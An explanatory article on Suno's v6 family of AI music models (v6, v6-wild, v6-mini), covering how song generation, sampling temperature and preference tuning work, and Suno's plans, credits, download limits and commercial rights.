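# Suno's v6 music models: v6, v6-wild and v6-mini

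## What is Suno, and what did it release in September 2026?

Suno is an online service that turns a written description into a finished song, with singing, instruments and lyrics. The company that runs it, also called Suno, is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. On 9 September 2026 it released three new models, v6, v6-wild and v6-mini (together, the v6 family), and retired all its earlier models. A model here is the trained software that produces the sound, which people use through the website and phone apps.

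Mikey Shulman, the chief executive, founded Suno in 2022 with Georg Kucsko, Martin Camacho and Keenan Freyberg. All four had worked together at Kensho, a financial technology company, according to *Suno*, Tianshi's company profile for Contrary Research. In a May 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Shulman recalled an early estimate that generating good music would require about a hundred times more computing power and model size than was feasible, so the founders began with software for analysing sound. The estimate no longer held once they found a much more efficient way to compress audio. Their first music generator made 12.5-second clips and did not always sing the words requested. They released an early version in 2023 as a bot on the chat service Discord and opened a website that December. Shulman said 90% of the traffic had moved to the site within five days.

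Suno's user, subscriber and revenue figures come from the company. On 25 February 2026 Shulman wrote that more than 100 million people had used Suno, that 2 million were paying subscribers and that annual recurring revenue had reached $300 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno*. Annual recurring revenue is the current rate of subscription income projected over a year. The 100 million includes everyone who ever tried the service, and about one in fifty of them was paying in February. Suno had still grown quickly. Tianshi puts the November 2025 figures at 1 million subscribers and $200 million. Investors valued the company at $2.45 billion that month and at $5.4 billion in June 2026, when it raised more than $400 million, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026). Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*,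 from the week of the v6 launch, still gives the February subscriber and revenue figures.

Shulman said that 90% of the people who open Suno on a given day come to make something, and he compares the service to gaming more readily than to music streaming. Tianshi reports that Suno was producing 7 million songs a day as of December 2025. That count includes songs nobody wanted, because Suno makes songs in pairs and a user may want only one or neither.

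### From a prompt to a song

The user opens the Create page, describes the song and presses the Create button. The prompt is everything the user supplies, which can include lyrics, recordings, images and video. It can also be a single sentence, such as "A synth pop song about having fun all night", the example in Suno's *Make a song in Simple Mode*. Each press of the button is a request. According to Suno's *Android Create*, a request returns two versions of the song, which appear in the user's Library, and the app shows a message when they are ready to play.

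Suno gives the user two versions of a song to choose from. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026), the company collects signals about which version a user prefers and learns from them which elements of a song people tend to enjoy. Suno uses these signals, called preference data, to tune later models.

Generating music on Suno uses credits, and each plan includes a fixed number per day or month. A request normally uses 10 credits, as with earlier models, though Suno's *v6 FAQ* warns that a prompt with many images and videos uses more. The credits cover both versions that a request produces, and they are used even if the user likes neither.

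Simple Mode is one of two ways to write a prompt. The user describes what they want in a single box, in ordinary language, and Suno does the rest, including writing the lyrics. Suno has separate functions for continuing a song (Extend) and for keeping its melody while changing its style (Cover). Users previously had to know which one to pick, but with the v6 family, Simple Mode chooses based on their request.

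Custom Mode has sliders and separate fields for style, lyrics and title. The style text, entered in the style field, describes the genre, instruments, voice and mood. One slider sets how strange the result may be, and another sets how closely it should follow the style text. Suno's *Can I use my own lyrics?* directs people to this mode if they want to give more detail or have written their own lyrics. Some Suno material and Tianshi's profile call it Advanced Mode.

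Users often keep working after the first pair of versions. They can keep the better one and lengthen it, replace a section or change a line, or they can rewrite the prompt and try again. Blake Crosley's *Suno Guide*, an independent manual, reports that a polished track typically took 50 to 100 credits, as many as five to ten ordinary requests. The figure comes from one user, who generated thousands of tracks on v5.5 and earlier models.

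### How a song generator works

Developers train a song generator on a very large number of recordings paired with descriptions. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it can predict which sounds are likely to go with a description. The model can then take a description that matches no existing recording and produce new audio that fits the patterns it has learned.

The main difficulty is the amount of data in a recording. Digital audio is a list of numbers that trace a sound wave, and Shulman gives the rate as 48,000 numbers a second. A three-minute song takes more than 8.6 million numbers for a single channel, and twice that in stereo. The lyrics of the same song, by contrast, might run to 300 words. Compression is therefore important because it replaces the list of numbers with a much shorter sequence of pieces that a model can handle and that software can turn back into sound.

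Shulman explained to Sequoia Capital how Suno handles a request for an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip. Language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, write lyrics from the cue "road trip". Suno expands "'90s hip-hop" into more detailed style cues. The music model then generates audio from both the lyrics and the style cues.

Suno's engineers deliberately gave the music model no list of notes or instruments. Shulman says this is because a model restricted to the 12 tones of Western music could never produce anything else, and that users have made microtonal music, which uses the pitches between those tones. The drawback is that the model produces voice and band as one sound, so a user who wants only the vocals needs another tool to separate the recording into stems, or individual parts.

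The method Shulman described is autoregression, which means producing a sequence one piece at a time, with each new piece depending on the prompt and on everything before it. In symbols, where the upright bar means "given":

P(song | prompt) = P(piece 1 | prompt) × P(piece 2 | piece 1, prompt) × P(piece 3 | pieces 1 and 2, prompt) × …

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software draws one at random, with likelier pieces drawn more often. An unusual draw in the opening bars changes what is likely afterwards, so small differences grow. This is why one request can return two different songs and the same prompt gives a different result the next day.

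The prompt limits how much the results can vary. Crosley compared ten generations from the style text "rock, energetic" with ten from a six-part description of garage rock that specified the bass, the drum sound and shouted male vocals. No two songs in the first batch sounded related, while those in the second shared a recognisable character but differed in melody and arrangement. The comparison relies on one listener's judgement and on models that Suno has since retired, but the result is what one would expect from a weighted random process.

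The main alternative is diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines a whole stretch of audio over many passes. Shulman said that Suno chose autoregression because it wanted complete songs of about three minutes, at a time when most systems made 10 or 12 seconds of music. He said that Suno accepted poorer sound in exchange, and admitted that every competitor's audio was crisper for a long time. He had already described a design based on the transformer, a type of neural network also used in chatbots, in Amplify Partners' *How to Build AI That Creates Music, with Suno CEO, Mikey Shulman* (2025).

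Both interviews predate v6, and Suno has been less forthcoming since. In Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner*, Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, declined to give specifics about how the v6 family works, saying only that Suno had trained the models from the ground up on a new set of data. Suno could have done that with either its old design or a new one. The v6 family may well still use autoregression, but nobody outside Suno can confirm it.

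### The versions before v6

According to a Suno model timeline, the company's first widely used music model was v2, from autumn 2023, which made songs of up to 1 minute 20 seconds. The table lists the main releases after v2. The dates come from Crosley's guide, and the changes come from Suno's announcements and its release notes, *What's New*.

| Model | Released | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| v3 | 21 March 2024 | Songs of two minutes, for all users |
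| v4 | 19 November 2024 | Better audio and sharper lyrics |
| v4.5 | 1 May 2025 | Songs of up to eight minutes |
| v5 | 23 September 2025 | Clearer sound and more natural voices |
| v4.5-all | 21 October 2025 | A new model for free accounts |
| v5.5 | 26 March 2026 | Personal features, such as singing in the user's own voice |

Progress in Suno's early versions was easy to see because the songs got longer. *Introducing v3* (Freyberg, 2024) presented two minutes as a full song. Version 3.5 doubled that to four minutes in May 2024, and Suno's *Introducing v4.5* announced an eight-minute limit a year later. The limit hasn't changed since, and it applies to all three new models, according to Suno's *What's new in v6?*. From v5 on, Suno's main claims have been about sound quality and personal features. Sound quality is harder for outsiders to verify than length, because listeners have to judge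 for themselves whether a voice is "natural".

Before v6, Suno released v4.5-all to replace its previous model for free accounts. According to TechRadar's *Suno just replaced its free AI music model with v4.5-all*, it brought "pro-level music creation" to people without a subscription. It came out four weeks after v5, so free users got a better model than before, but one that was already a version behind.

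Suno v5.5 introduced Custom Models, private versions of a Suno model that a subscriber tunes on at least six uploaded tracks. In *Suno v5.5*, Shulman (2026) called these features a foundation for the next generation of models, which Suno planned to launch with the music industry later that year.

### The launch of 9 September 2026

That generation was v6. Shulman (2026), in *Introducing v6*, named Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe among the industry partners with whom Suno had developed it, and described three models:

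- v6 is the flagship, meant for precise and polished results when the user knows what the song should be.
- v6-wild is for exploration, with output that is more varied and harder to predict.
- v6-mini is a faster, more efficient model that is open to everyone, while v6 and v6-wild require a paid plan.

Shulman wrote that Suno had "for the first time" built a suite of models for the different people who use it, from professional producers to music lovers. The new part is that subscribers can choose between two models of the same generation, v6 and v6-wild, which are designed to produce different kinds of results. Suno had offered several models at once for years, but they were successive versions. In May 2026, Tianshi counted six on the Create page, from v3.5 to v5.5. Free accounts already had a separate model, v4.5-all, and now have one from the current generation.

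Suno also said in the announcement that the v6 family lets users ask in plain language for a change to one section, or to a single word of the lyrics, without altering the rest of the song. According to Suno, one request can also combine the vocals of one song with the drums of another, or take a guitar riff from a recording and build a beat around it. Shulman added that Suno was developing another kind of product, built around individual artists who choose to take part and are paid when they do.

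## How do v6, v6-wild and v6-mini differ?

Suno presents v6 as the precise model, v6-wild as the unpredictable one and v6-mini as the fast one. *Suno launches v6, v6-wild and v6-mini* (Knol, 2026), a short guide from the AI consultancy DataNorth, attributes the split to how predictable the user wants the output to be. This explains the difference between v6 and v6-wild, which are available to the same subscribers, but not v6-mini, which Suno distinguishes by its speed and its availability to free accounts. Suno's announcement and help pages give no measurements of any of these differences.

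### v6, the precise model

In the announcement, Shulman calls v6 "reliable, precise" and writes that it delivers polished music "across every genre and style". Two of Suno's help pages, *Current Models* and the page on what is new in v6, use "a wide range" instead of "every". The difference matters to anyone who works in a less common style, because v6 could handle that style badly and the help pages would still be accurate.

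Suno intends v6 for people who already know what they want to hear, and it promises that the model is precise and reliable. For example, a songwriter with finished lyrics might ask for a slow country song with a banjo, a low female voice and no drums before the second verse. If v6 is precise, both versions should follow these instructions. If it is also reliable, the same should happen when the songwriter repeats the request the next day. Suno hasn't said how often v6 may miss an instruction, but a subscriber can get a rough estimate by running one detailed prompt several times and counting the instructions it follows.

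Suno's help pages also describe v6 as "balanced" and recommend it for everyday creation, so it is the default for subscribers as well as the model for specialist work. Suno advises starting with v6 for the most control over the result.

### v6-wild, the exploratory model

Shulman describes v6-wild as "less predictable and more varied", with unexpected, textured and ambitious results. Suno adds on its help page that the model blends genres and gives results that "push further from the prompt".

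Variety and closeness to the prompt are separate properties. A model could return ten very different country songs that all include the requested banjo, or ten similar songs that all leave it out. Suno's wording covers both variety and departure from the prompt, so v6-wild is behaving as described if it drops the banjo and adds a synthesiser.

Brody explained the reasoning in an interview for Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*. He said musicians and producers had repeatedly told Suno that they often weren't looking for "the single best output" but wanted a brainstorming partner to help them think more widely about the music they could make. He called v6-wild Suno's most creative model yet.

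On this account, Suno built its least dependable model largely for its most skilled users. This makes some sense, because a producer can take one good idea from a flawed recording and rebuild the rest, while a beginner needs the whole song to work. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos, then finishes the songs with his producers. An untidy generated version matters little to someone who works that way. But Gatie did not say which model he uses, and Suno hasn't published the feedback that Brody summarised.

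Brody also told Axios that all three new models follow detailed instructions better than the old ones did. v6-wild could follow them less closely than v6 and still improve on the old models, which Suno has retired.

### v6-mini, the fast model

Suno describes v6-mini as "a lighter, faster variant", suited to quick ideas, generating in large numbers and trying out a concept "before committing to a full generation". v6-mini has the same eight-minute limit as the other two models, so "full generation" presumably means a request to v6 or v6-wild rather than a longer song.

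Suno's boldest comparison is about v6-mini, which Shulman says gives better and faster results than any free model on any music creation platform. The announcement names no competitors and includes no test results, so listening tests are a better way to check the claim.

In its FAQ, Suno calls v6-mini the fastest version of its premium models, but it doesn't promise that v6-mini matches v6 in quality. The difference in waiting time may be small. Speaking of the new models in general, Brody told Engadget that users can listen to a track within seconds of writing a prompt.

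### The three models compared

The table sets out what Suno has documented about each model at launch.

| | v6 | v6-wild | v6-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Precise, polished results from a clear idea | Surprises, mixed genres, new directions | Quick sketches and large numbers of attempts |
| Plans | Pro and Premier | Pro and Premier | All, including Free |
| Maximum length | 8 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
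| Shared abilities | Plain-language edits, mashups, sampling, and prompts with text, audio, images or video | Same | Same |
| Documented limits | No stated rate of success in following instructions | Results may depart from the prompt | No promise of the precision Suno claims for v6 |

Suno's pages use "v6" for both the flagship model and the whole family, sometimes within a few lines, which makes some differences between the models harder to work out. For example, Suno writes that v6 powers Suno Sounds, a tool for making samples and sound effects, and the tools for extending or covering a song. It's unclear from the page whether those tools use v6-mini or the flagship for free users.

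All three models can produce songs up to eight minutes long, but Suno recommends an option called Max Mode for songs longer than two minutes and for keeping the vocals and style consistent through a whole track. Max Mode uses more credits, and Suno considers the standard mode sufficient for shorter songs. This advice suggests that the vocals and style of a long song are more likely to change partway through in standard mode.

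### Working with more than one model

Suno expects subscribers to switch between models during a project. Shulman suggests taking ideas from v6-wild "back into v6 for further refinement". The description of v6-mini similarly implies sketching a song in v6-mini and making the finished version in v6.

The announcement doesn't give the steps, but the tools suggest them. The songwriter could start with a short, open prompt in v6-wild and make several pairs of versions. Once one has a good melody, they could switch to v6 in the menu at the top right of the Create form and make a Cover to keep the melody. The style text can now be much more specific, because the songwriter has heard what the song could be.

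Four requests to v6-wild and two to v6 would normally use 60 credits and return 12 versions. That is within the range of 50 to 100 credits that Crosley reported for a polished track on the earlier models.

Using v6 to make a Cover of a v6-wild song creates a new recording, which may smooth out the odd texture that made the original attractive. Suno recommends Max Mode for covers that should stay close to the original, which suggests that ordinary covers can move away from it. If the appeal is the sound itself, it may be better to keep the v6-wild recording and edit only the part that fails.

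As far as Suno's pages show, sketching in v6-mini saves time but not credits. The FAQ lists a normal price of 10 credits per request and mentions no discount for v6-mini. Sketching in v6-mini first makes most sense for someone who wants to hear many ideas quickly, or who starts on a free account and subscribes later.

### Why precision and variety pull against each other

Suno would have had difficulty making one model both exact and surprising, because a song generator's surprises come from unlikely choices, and many of those are mistakes.

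Suno's earlier models built a song one piece at a time, choosing each piece by a random draw. Each piece was a discrete unit representing a small bit of audio, according to an interview by Yang in the newsletter *Behind the Craft*. A model of this kind can score every candidate for the next piece, and software converts the scores into probabilities before the draw.

The sampling temperature is a number that controls this conversion. The software divides each score by the temperature T before turning it into a probability:

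probability of an option = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all options

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the three powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the leading option has a probability of 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or about 67%. At a temperature of 2, the scores are halved to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the leading option's probability falls to 51%.

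| Temperature | Option with score 2 | Option with score 1 | Option with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

(Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Temperature changes the gaps between the options but not their ranking. The effect grows with each draw. Over ten independent draws like this one, far fewer than a song takes, the chance of never picking the weakest option is about 39% at a temperature of 1 and 13% at a temperature of 2.

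The weakest option might be an unusual chord that makes the chorus memorable, or it might be a slurred word or a drum hit in the wrong place. A higher temperature makes all of these more likely, because the calculation uses only the score, not the reason it is low. A developer can limit the mistakes by discarding the least likely options before the draw, but this can also discard the unusual chord. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the best-scored options, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With top-k set to 2 and a temperature of 1, the weakest option in the example is removed and the other two get 73% and 27%.

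Developers can also change how strongly the prompt affects each choice. This setting is the guidance strength. In its usual form, the model scores every option twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The difference between the two scores shows what the prompt contributes, and the software multiplies that difference by the guidance strength w:

guided score = score without prompt + w × (score with prompt − score without prompt)

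In the country song, the model might be choosing what to play in the opening bar. Without a prompt, it gives the piano a score of 2, the guitar 1 and the banjo 0, because pianos are more common in its training data. With the prompt, the scores are 1, 1 and 2. At a guidance strength of 1, the software uses the prompted scores as they are and the banjo gets 58%. At a strength of 2, the guided scores become 0, 1 and 4, and the banjo gets 94%. (A real model chooses small units of sound rather than whole instruments, but the arithmetic is the same.)

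Strong guidance therefore gives the songwriter the banjo nearly every time and makes the openings more alike. Weak guidance makes the piano more likely again. Guidance differs from low temperature, which favours whatever already has the highest score, whether or not the user asked for it. In this example, guidance raises the banjo from last place to first.

Suno's two claims about v6-wild would fit these settings quite well. A higher temperature would make the results more varied, and weaker guidance would make them follow the prompt less closely. Suno hasn't confirmed that it uses either setting for this purpose, and training can also produce both effects.

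### How tuning on preferences narrows the output

Suno tunes its models on preference data, the records of which version in a pair users liked better. Brody told Music Business Worldwide (*Suno launches v6 AI music models*, 2026) that much of what makes the models better is "not the data it is trained on", and he credited their design and preference tuning. He also told Axios that Suno had carried over what it learned about preferences from its earlier models. So although Suno trained the v6 family from scratch, the tastes of people who used the older models still influence it.

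Tuning of this kind can reduce variety even when every recorded preference is genuine. In a standard method, developers estimate a preference score for each kind of output and then adjust the model towards this target:

tuned probability = original probability × e^(preference score ÷ β), rescaled so that all probabilities add up to 100%

The number β (beta) sets how closely the tuned model must stay to the original. A small β allows large changes.

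Suppose the original model makes smooth choruses half the time and rough ones the other half. When users hear one of each, 60% prefer the smooth one, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. With β at 0.1, a common choice for language models, the method raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The target is then a model that makes smooth choruses 98% of the time.

Four in ten listeners preferred the rough chorus, but they would now hardly ever hear one. A real model may not go this far, because developers can choose a larger β or stop the training early. Still, a moderate majority preference can lead to nearly uniform output, because the method rewards the version most likely to win each comparison and does not reward variety.

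The loss also affects the data that Suno collects next. If both versions in a pair have smooth choruses, Suno can't learn from the user's choice whether people want rough ones. A model like v6-wild could help, since its pairs should differ more, although Suno hasn't given that as a reason for making it.

Some second-hand evidence suggests that Suno had this problem in mind. Roo Knows, a newsletter whose publisher sells Suno prompts, reports that Brody described the models as overfitting to what people enjoy on average, which pulls the results towards pop. Overfitting here means following the recorded preferences too closely. The newsletter also describes v6-wild as deliberately less tuned to average taste. Because the newsletter doesn't identify the interview, the reported remark is weaker evidence than Brody's statements to Engadget and Axios, but it is consistent with what he told Engadget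 about musicians who don't want the single best output.

Roo Knows also reports that a Japanese reviewer tried the models on launch day and found about half of the v6-wild results unusable. One person's sample can't establish a failure rate, but even if half the results were unusable, v6-wild could be useful for exploring. Each request returns two versions, so if each independently had an even chance of working, three requests in four would return at least one usable song. A 50% failure rate would be much harder to accept in v6, where the user expects both versions to follow the instructions.

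### How developers make a faster model

The usual way to speed up a model is to make it smaller. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the computer calculates with them to produce each piece of output. At 16 bits each, four billion parameters take up about 8 gigabytes of memory and one billion take up about 2. A smaller model needs less calculation and can run on cheaper hardware, but it can store less detail about rare styles and unusual voices.

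Distillation recovers some of what the smaller model loses. Developers train a large model, the teacher, then train a smaller one, the student, to reproduce its output. In the temperature example, the student would get more information from each example because it would learn the full set of probabilities, 67%, 24% and 9%, rather than only which option came next in one recording. The student usually also picks up the teacher's tendencies, including any narrowness from preference tuning.

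A third way to reduce computation is to use fewer generation steps. With diffusion models, developers can train a student model to reach a similar result in fewer passes. If the original model needs 50 passes and the student needs 8, the student needs about a sixth of the computation, even with the same number of parameters. Autoregressive models, the type Suno used before v6, generate pieces of audio in order and can't skip passes this way. Developers can instead compress the audio into fewer pieces per second or have the model predict several pieces at once.

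ACE-Step 1.5, an openly released music model, also comes in variants, called Turbo, SFT and Base. People can download it and run it on their own computers, so they can see settings that Suno keeps private. *ACESTEP XL 1.5 Full Inference Tutorial*, by MonsterMMORPG, describes an application built around the larger XL version. MonsterMMORPG develops that application and is an enthusiast for the model rather than a neutral judge.

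In this application, Turbo is the quick default, recommended for a first test of the computer and the workflow. For remixing an existing song, the author recommends SFT, which normally stands for supervised fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples. Some functions work only with Base, so a user who picks Turbo can't use them. By contrast, Suno lists the same abilities for v6-mini as for the rest of the family.

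The application also has separate settings for the number of generation steps and for temperature, top-k and top-p, because ACE-Step combines two kinds of model. A language model plans the music as a series of codes, and a diffusion model turns the plan into sound. Temperature affects the plan, and the number of steps affects how long the diffusion model takes to produce the sound. Another setting, quantisation, stores the parameters with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller graphics card.

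MonsterMMORPG recommends a workflow similar to Suno's sequence of exploring and then refining. The user tries new random seeds (the numbers that determine the random draws) until one gives a good result. The user then keeps that seed and changes one word or setting at a time, so that any difference in the result comes from that change. Moving from v6-wild to v6 is less controlled because the model itself also changes.

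### What Suno has not disclosed

Suno has not published the size of any of the three models. It has also not disclosed whether v6-wild is a separately trained model or a differently tuned v6. Its help page calls v6-wild "a more experimental take on v6", which would fit at least four arrangements:

- Suno trained v6-wild separately, perhaps on a different selection of music.
- Both models come from the same initial training, and v6-wild then had less preference tuning or a different kind.
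- The two are the same model with different settings for temperature or guidance.
- The music model is the same, but Suno's software rewrites the user's prompt more freely before passing it on.

The last possibility is realistic because Suno already expands short style descriptions into longer ones, and its Variety slider works by changing the style text.

If v6 and v6-wild differ only in their settings, a subscriber might get close to v6-wild by raising v6's Weirdness slider. If Suno trained v6-wild on other music, v6-wild might produce sounds that v6 can't produce at any slider setting. Comparing many results from both models would show how much they differ, but it couldn't identify the cause with certainty, since changes in tuning and temperature can have similar effects.

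Suno has also said little about v6-mini. The word "lighter" suggests fewer parameters, and a "version of our premium v6 models" could well be a model distilled from them, but neither phrase confirms it. Waiting times can't confirm it either, because the same model returns songs sooner on faster hardware or more machines, and a small model on busy servers may look slower to users than a large one on idle servers.

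## Who can use which model, and what does it cost?

Suno limits free accounts to v6-mini, so free users can't try v6 with their own prompts. Blake Crosley therefore advises anyone considering Suno for professional work to judge it on a paid plan.

At launch Suno sold two paid plans, Pro and Premier, the only two named in its v6 FAQ. It has since added Platinum, which includes everything in Premier and is sold only through the website. The table follows Suno's pricing page as Crosley read it on 25 November 2026. Toolradar's *Suno Pricing 2026*, checked on 21 November, gives the same price, credits and downloads for Platinum. CostBench's *All Suno Plans & Pricing*, last checked on 5 November, matches the table on Pro and Premier but leaves out Platinum.

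| | Free | Pro | Premier | Platinum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $0 | $10 | $30 | $120 |
| Price per month, billed yearly | – | $8 | $24 | $100 |
| Song credits | 50 a day | 2,500 a month | 10,000 a month | 15,000 a month |
| Models | v6-mini | All three | All three | All three |
| Songs in progress at once | 4, shared queue | 10, priority queue | 10, priority queue | 10, priority queue |
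| Longest audio upload | 8 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Extend, cover or change speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crop, fade, replace or add a section | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stem separation | No | Two methods | Three methods | Three methods |
| Custom Models | No | Up to 3 | Up to 3, shareable | Up to 3, shareable |
| Suno Studio | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Download allowance | Trial downloads only | 20 a month | 60 a month | 120 a month |
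| Commercial use | No | Downloaded songs | Downloaded songs | Downloaded songs |

Suno Studio is a browser-based production suite with a multitrack timeline for arranging recordings and stems. Yearly billing takes 20% off Pro and Premier and about 17% off Platinum. Yearly subscribers still receive their credits monthly, according to Suno's *What rights do I have with a paid subscription?*.

Platinum costs four times as much as Premier for one and a half times the song credits and twice the downloads. Platinum's 120 downloads would cost $60 at Premier's rate, so the plan is hard to justify for someone who only wants songs. It also includes 20,000 visual credits a month, which are separate from song credits and are used for images and video clips.

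### How far the credits go

A request normally uses 10 credits, so Pro's 2,500 credits cover 250 requests, or 500 songs. The next table gives the same calculation for each paid plan at the standard monthly price. It excludes the surcharges for Max Mode and for many images and videos.

| | Pro | Premier | Platinum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a month | 250 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Songs a month | 500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
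| Downloads a month | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| Downloads as a share of songs | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Price per request | $0.04 | $0.03 | $0.08 |
| Price per included download | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

With yearly billing, an included download costs $0.40 on Pro and Premier and about $0.83 on Platinum.

A free account's 50 daily credits cover five requests, or 10 songs. Someone who used them all every day for 30 days would make 300 songs, 60% of what a Pro subscriber can make in a month. For $10, Pro subscribers mainly get access to v6 and v6-wild, the editing tools, and the right to download and sell their songs.

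Unused monthly credits expire when the next month's arrive. According to Suno's help article *What type of plan do I have?*, subscribers who run out early get up to 50 credits a day until then. CostBench says they don't, based on users' posts, but Crosley found the same rule in another Suno help article as recently as November. A Pro subscriber who runs out ten days early could still make about 50 requests in that time.

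Subscribers can also buy extra credits, which don't expire but work only while a subscription is active. Their price is unclear. CostBench lists $8 for 2,500 credits and $24 for 10,000, but it also mentions a user who paid $4 for 500. The first two prices match the monthly cost of Pro and Premier on yearly billing, so CostBench may have confused the plans with the extra credits. At $4 for 500, each extra credit would cost twice as much as a credit in a Pro plan.

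### Making a song and taking it away

Users spend credits to make a song, but saving it as a file now counts against a separate download allowance. Suno introduced the allowance on 3 September 2026, six days before it released the v6 family, and had announced it in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026). Before the change, Pro and Premier subscribers could download as many songs as they liked, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*.

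Songs that stay on Suno don't touch the allowance. On every plan, users can play them and share links to them without limit. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* explains what counts when a song leaves the platform:

- One song uses one download, whatever the file format.
- Downloading the same song again is free, and its stems come with it.
- Failed or interrupted downloads don't count.
- Unused downloads expire at the end of the billing month.

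A songwriter could save an MP3 of a song today, a higher-quality WAV file tomorrow and the separate vocals next week, and all three would count as one download.

Downloading songs made before September also uses the allowance. *Suno Download Limits*, by the competing music service Mubert, gives the example of a Pro subscriber with 400 songs, who would need 20 months and $200 in subscriptions to download them all. On Premier, it would take seven months and cost $210.

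Some people had already paid for a year's subscription with unlimited downloads. Suno's FAQ offers them only the option to cancel and doesn't mention a refund. The terms make payments non-refundable unless Suno decides otherwise, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms.

Subscribers who work in Suno Studio can download from it without limit. Suno describes this as protection for professional workflows, but the FAQ doesn't cover opening a finished song in Studio only to export it. A Premier subscriber who plans to release more than 60 songs a month therefore can't be sure that Studio will let them download every song.

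Suno says the limits are meant to stop "bad actors" from exporting music in bulk. Music Business Worldwide connects this with people who upload masses of generated tracks to streaming services, in some cases to collect royalties from artificial plays. The limits make bulk exporting more expensive. Exporting 500 songs a month used to take one Pro subscription at $10. Without extra downloads, it now takes 25 subscriptions, which cost $250 in total.

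### Whether credits or downloads run out first

A Pro subscriber can download only one in 25 of the songs the plan can make. This limits many people less than it seems, because most generated songs are rejected versions or early attempts. How much it limits a user depends on how many credits they spend on each song worth keeping.

Pro's 2,500 credits and 20 downloads work out at 125 credits, or 12 to 13 requests, per download. Users who spend more than that on each finished song run out of credits first, and those who spend less run out of downloads. Platinum also works out at 125 credits per download, and Premier at about 167.

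Crosley's estimate of 50 to 100 credits for a polished track is below all of these. At that rate, a Pro subscriber could finish 25 to 50 tracks a month but download only 20 of them. CostBench has collected reports from users who needed from 20 to more than 100 attempts to get one satisfactory song. If each attempt was one request, they used at least 200 credits per song, which would limit a Pro subscriber to 12 songs a month at most. Neither figure comes from a test of v6.

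The download limit is hardest on people who need many songs and aren't very selective. For example, a video maker might want new background music every day and usually accept one of the first two versions. Thirty tracks would use about 300 credits, about an eighth of the Pro allotment, but would require ten more downloads than Pro includes.

Suno sells additional downloads, but Mubert found no price for them in the help pages or the announcement as of 14 October 2026. Upgrading to Premier would cost the video maker another $20, or $2 for each of the ten extra tracks, so buying single downloads would be cheaper if they cost less than $2 each.

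### Selling a song

Since 3 September, Suno's terms have allowed commercial use only of songs that the user has downloaded through an approved channel. A subscriber with 500 finished songs and 20 downloads can therefore release or license 20 of them that month. Subscribers can put songs downloaded this way on streaming services, sell them as an album or use them in films and games, and Suno takes no share of the earnings.

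The terms prohibit any copy made outside Suno's own download channels, including a recording of a song as it plays. Suno also reserves the right to mark audio with a watermark or fingerprint that identifies the plan and whether the download was permitted. It can close the accounts of people who break the terms, though Music Business Worldwide notes that Suno hasn't explained how it would detect them.

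Cancelling a subscription doesn't affect songs the user has already downloaded. According to Mubert, the terms give the user perpetual commercial rights to those songs. Songs still in the library fall under the limits for free accounts, so Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights* recommends downloading everything intended for release before cancelling. Suno's help page *Who owns my songs after I cancel my subscription?* lets former subscribers distribute any song they made while subscribed and doesn't mention downloads, but it predates the limits, so relying on it now would be risky.

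Suno is also inconsistent about songs made on a free account. In its August FAQ, it promises commercial rights in "any song" a paying subscriber downloads. But Crosley quotes another help article in which Suno says that subscribing does not, by default, give users commercial rights in songs they made earlier on the free plan. Someone who makes a promising song with v6-mini and then subscribes should assume the stricter rule applies. Making a new version on the paid plan may not secure commercial rights either, because Suno has separate rules for remixes.

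Suno's terms bar commercial use of Remixes on every plan, even after a permitted download. Music Business Worldwide describes Remixes as songs that other users have reworked with the maker's permission. Terms.Law applies the ban more widely, to anything made with Suno's remix features, which include covers and extensions according to Suno's pricing page. However, Crosley reports that under Suno's Remix FAQ, people can sell a remix of their own song if they were subscribed when they made both the original and the remix.

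This matters to subscribers who use v6 to make a Cover of their own v6-wild song. The FAQ lets them sell that Cover, but the terms might not under the wider reading. Anyone with money at stake may want to ask Suno for a written answer.

### Ownership and copyright

Subscribers get permission to sell their output, and Suno also transfers any ownership it has in that output to them. In the version of the terms that ConductAtlas captured on 4 September 2026, Suno "hereby assigns to you all of its right, title and interest" in the output it owns from a subscriber's submissions. However, if the law recognises no copyright in a recording, Suno has no copyright to transfer.

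Suno warns subscribers that commercial rights don't guarantee copyright protection. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements, and that writing prompts doesn't meet this standard. Other countries may decide differently.

If a songwriter writes the lyrics of a country song and v6 produces the music, the lyrics belong to the songwriter on any plan, as Suno's *What if I have a free plan but wrote my own lyrics?* confirms. The banjo melody and the singer's voice may belong to nobody. The songwriter could sell the song but might not be able to stop a rival from copying the melody. Crosley suggests recording live instruments over the stems or rearranging the song by hand, because both add human work that copyright can protect.

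Suno has also changed how it describes ownership. Dynamoi's *Do I Own AI Music?* reports that Suno had told subscribers they received commercial rights but might not technically own their songs. In the help article that Crosley quotes, Suno considers subscribers the owners of songs they created while subscribed.

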